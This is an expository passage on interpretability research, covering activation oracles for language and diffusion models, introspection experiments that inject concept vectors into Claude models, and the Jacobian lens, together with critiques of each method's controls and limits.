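Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA in 2024, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as a remedy for this mismatch. It has two stages:

1. A language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question about it and the answer. The target model reads the control prompt while the researchers record its activations.
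2. The researchers fine-tune a decoder, also a language model, to give that answer when it receives the activations and the question.

The activations enter the decoder at placeholders, which are dummy tokens in front of the question. One rule scales the activation h to the length of the placeholder's own state v, then adds the two:

v′ = v + (‖v‖ / ‖h‖) h

If v is (3, 4), with length 5, and h is (0, 10), with length 10, the rule halves h and gives (3, 9).

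This rule comes from *Activation Oracles*, in which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider mixture of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. Each addition to the mixture improved performance on tasks unlike those in training. In one test, they applied their decoder, which they call an activation oracle, to a model fine-tuned to play Taboo. The model had to make the user guess "tree" without using the word. The oracle named both the goal of the game and the secret word.

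A correct answer can still come from the oracle's own reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls one form of this problem text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text that the target model was processing and answers from that. Suppose the text is "the animal that spins webs" and the oracle is asked which animal the model is representing. An oracle that recovers the text can answer "spider" even if the target model never inferred it. The Taboo result is less open to this objection because the word never appears in the text, although the oracle might infer it from the model's hints.

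### Reading a picture before it is finished

Yamamoto and colleagues built an activation oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator has 1,024 image positions, so a small network condenses their activations into 64 vectors, which replace the placeholders in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers generated 500,000 pictures and had GPT-5.6 Luna write about 2.5 million question-answer pairs about the prompts and finished pictures. They trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 denoising steps.

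Some questions are about details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing. Others are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is just "capital letter a". For comparison, an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model answered the same questions from the picture decoded at the same step. The table gives accuracy at step 6 on 3,000 new questions of each kind.

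| Basis for the answer | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Question and activations from the wrong picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Question and decoded picture (vision-language model) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Question and the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle also beat the vision-language model at steps 13 and 21, though by less than at step 6. Across the three steps, its accuracy stayed roughly stable on details in the prompt and tended to rise on other details. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned the scores in the table. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had also written the training answers, was the judge in the main evaluation, but the two judges agreed on at least 90% of the oracle's answers. No human raters checked them.

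The comparison with the vision-language model favours the oracle, which was trained on millions of questions about unfinished pictures. A fairer comparison would use a vision-language model fine-tuned on the decoded pictures with the same questions.

Some properties become readable earlier than others. Accuracy on lighting, viewpoint, and the placement and presence of objects improved little after step 6, which suggests that the generator determines them early. This fits the finding that depth is readable early in older versions of Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose much more for textures, exact types of object, clothing, hair and colour. The sharpest rise came between steps 6 and 13 for colour and material, and between steps 13 and 21 for the number of objects. However, a small gain can also mean that a question was easy to guess from the start, since questions about presence, for example,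 usually have yes-or-no answers.

These oracles read only the image positions. Yamamoto and colleagues describe a parallel study in which Dahary and colleagues trained a similar reader on the text positions of diffusion transformers, using pictures of one person each. That study found that the text positions also hold substantial information about the finished picture, even at early steps. This agrees with the evidence from FLUX.2 that text positions take in information from images.

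### What the controls leave open

In the first control, the oracle scored 35.9% from the questions alone, even though the researchers had filtered out many that were easy to guess, so its 66.6% score can't be attributed entirely to the activations. The second control gives the oracle normal activations from a different picture, to test whether it relies only on what Stable Diffusion usually draws. With the right activations, the oracle scores 29 percentage points higher than in this second control, so they must give it some information about the individual picture.

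The oracle may get only part of its answer from the activations and infer the rest. Suppose it recovers "a snowy street at night" from the activations. It can then answer that the people are wearing coats, because people usually wear coats in snow, even if the generator has not yet determined anyone's clothing. Shuffling the activations cannot detect this inference, because it removes the information about snow along with everything else.

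Yamamoto and colleagues partly addressed the problem by giving the prompt to two ordinary models, one of which also received the decoded picture. The oracle beat both on details the prompt leaves open. But neither model had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples how Stable Diffusion fills in such details. Training the same decoder on the same questions, with prompts instead of activations, would show how much of the oracle's score this learning can explain.

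There is also a more basic limit. If the program adds no new noise after the start, the latent at step 6 and the prompt together determine the finished picture. In the notation used earlier,

H(picture | latent at step 6, prompt) = 0

A powerful enough decoder could in principle work out the remaining 22 steps itself, so a correct answer at step 6 is not evidence that the generator has already computed that answer. Researchers keep probes simple to limit this kind of inference, but the oracle is a language model with 8 billion parameters.

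### Using the oracle to change the picture

Yamamoto and colleagues next tested whether the activations that the oracle reads affect the picture. They trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the generator, to make the oracle prefer a desired answer. Its main training loss was

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)))

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities that the oracle gives to the tokens of the desired and undesired answers. For the question about the medium of a picture, suppose "Pencil" starts at −3 and "Photography" at −1. The loss is then 2.13. If training reverses the two values, it falls to 0.13.

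Such training produced the desired look more often than two alternatives did, though it could have found changes that fool the oracle without changing the picture. One alternative trained the LoRA in the same way but through the vision-language model. The other, Concept Sliders, learns from pairs of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The table shows average success rates for eight attributes under three limits on how much the picture may change, as measured by DreamSim, an image-similarity score.

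| Limit on change | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

The advantage is largest under the tightest limit and small under the loosest. The researchers chose the strength of each method on the same 32 prompts per attribute used for the scores, so all the numbers are somewhat optimistic. The result is good evidence that the oracle reads something connected to style and lighting. But the eight attributes, such as watercolour, sepia and rain, affect the whole picture, so the result doesn't test relations such as "above" or the details of single objects.

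The oracle can also help locate the parts of the generator that matter for an attribute. The researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or blue door. They then scored 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and the small networks between them:

score = (output in run A − output in run B) · g

where g measures how a small change in the component's output would shift the oracle's preference between the two answers. To check the ranking, they patched the top components' outputs from one run into the other at every step. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of pictures, compared with 33% for components ranked with the vision-language model and 8% for random ones. With 32 components, the figures were 86%, 60% and 13%.

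The oracle's ranking was much better for artistic style and wetness but only slightly better, or no better, for the main subject and door colour. Some of the top components, especially in the first block, matter for every attribute. To test whether the rankings were specific to each attribute, the researchers trained a LoRA on only the top eight components. It succeeded in 34% of pictures, compared with 17% when it was trained on the top eight for a different attribute. The oracle is therefore a useful guide to where to intervene, even if some of its answers are its own inferences.

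### Asking a model about its own states

A language model can describe its own states without a separate oracle, but the description may bear little relation to them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it did addition by the method taught in schools, which it had not used. To check such a report, an experimenter needs to know what the state contains, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, inserted known content into the model's states.

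Lindsey recorded a model's activation for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for "dust". He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent.

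Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals had high false-positive rates. The injected vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

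In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injected concept and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept was "ocean", so it had affected the model's output even though the model didn't report detecting it. Lindsey also warns that details in successful reports, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

Noticing an injection and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. These could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model may therefore be right that it is in an unusual state but name that state out of a habit of guessing certain words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and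 colleagues) also found no false positives, and detection was strongest when the model responded as a trained assistant.

Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. This dependence must run through internal processing, not through the model reading its own earlier output. His injections test these three conditions well. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, but he has only indirect evidence for this. Because injection is artificial, the success rate does not measure how accurate ordinary self-reports are.

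### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the states that Claude models can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in layer l affects the final layer at the same and later positions. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

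J_l = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_l)

lens(h_l) = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l))

W is the model's matrix for turning final activations into token scores, and norm is its usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging matters because a direction might promote "spider" in one sentence by accident. If it does so across many contexts, it is more likely to represent something the model could put into words when needed. The logit lens is the same calculation without J_l.

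For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test shows that the target model used the concept, whereas an oracle's answer of "spider" could be the oracle's own inference.

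In another test, the researchers found a vector for each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the lens part from changing in response.

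However, lens directions do not control all of a model's behavior. Given a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When researchers replaced the "Spanish" lens direction with the "French" one, the model named French and Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can use it. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that a workspace theory reduced to reportability is scientifically trivial, and that the lens has reportability built into its mathematics. *Anthropic's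 global workvibes theory*, summarising Hoel, adds that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

Hoel is partly right about the mathematics, since a direction chosen for its effect on words should be better at changing an answer than a leftover direction. But that does not explain why the same swap changes the named author but not the language of the continuation. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer an account that does not need the comparison with the brain. They show that the lens favours "coherent" directions, roughly those along which small changes grow and have consistent effects, and they take no position on the workspace. The evidence that models use these directions in reasoning does not depend on the comparison with the brain either.

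### What words add to a probe, and what they bring with them

A probe predicts one property, which the experimenter has to choose and label in advance. Chen and colleagues' depth probe, for example, could not have detected that a person was repairing a bicycle. An oracle can answer many questions after one round of training, including some that its designers didn't think of, so it is a good source of ideas for interventions.

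The oracle's answers also depend on the vocabulary and assumptions in its training. Yamamoto and colleagues discarded answers such as "unknown", so their oracle had little opportunity to learn that a detail might still be undecided. If asked for the colour of a hat at step 6, it will probably name one even if the colour isn't settled. An experimenter could check whether it is settled by copying the state at step 6 and finishing the picture several times with a little fresh noise. If the hat is sometimes red and sometimes blue, the oracle's "red" was a prediction about a detail that was still undecided.

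A correct answer can also hide how a model encodes the information. Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" and "yours". An oracle trained to answer "black" or "white" could convert these labels into colors, as the nonlinear probes did, and its answers would not show which encoding the model uses.

The Jacobian lens avoids some of these problems because it uses the model's own output matrix and has no separate describer to add knowledge. But it can only represent concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It also lists words without their relations, so a list containing "square", "circle" and "above" does not show which shape is on top.

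A model can use information that the lens does not show in words. Sonnet 4.5 needed the line length to continue a text with lines of limited width, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping one number's direction for another's did not change where the lines ended. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same kind of swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.
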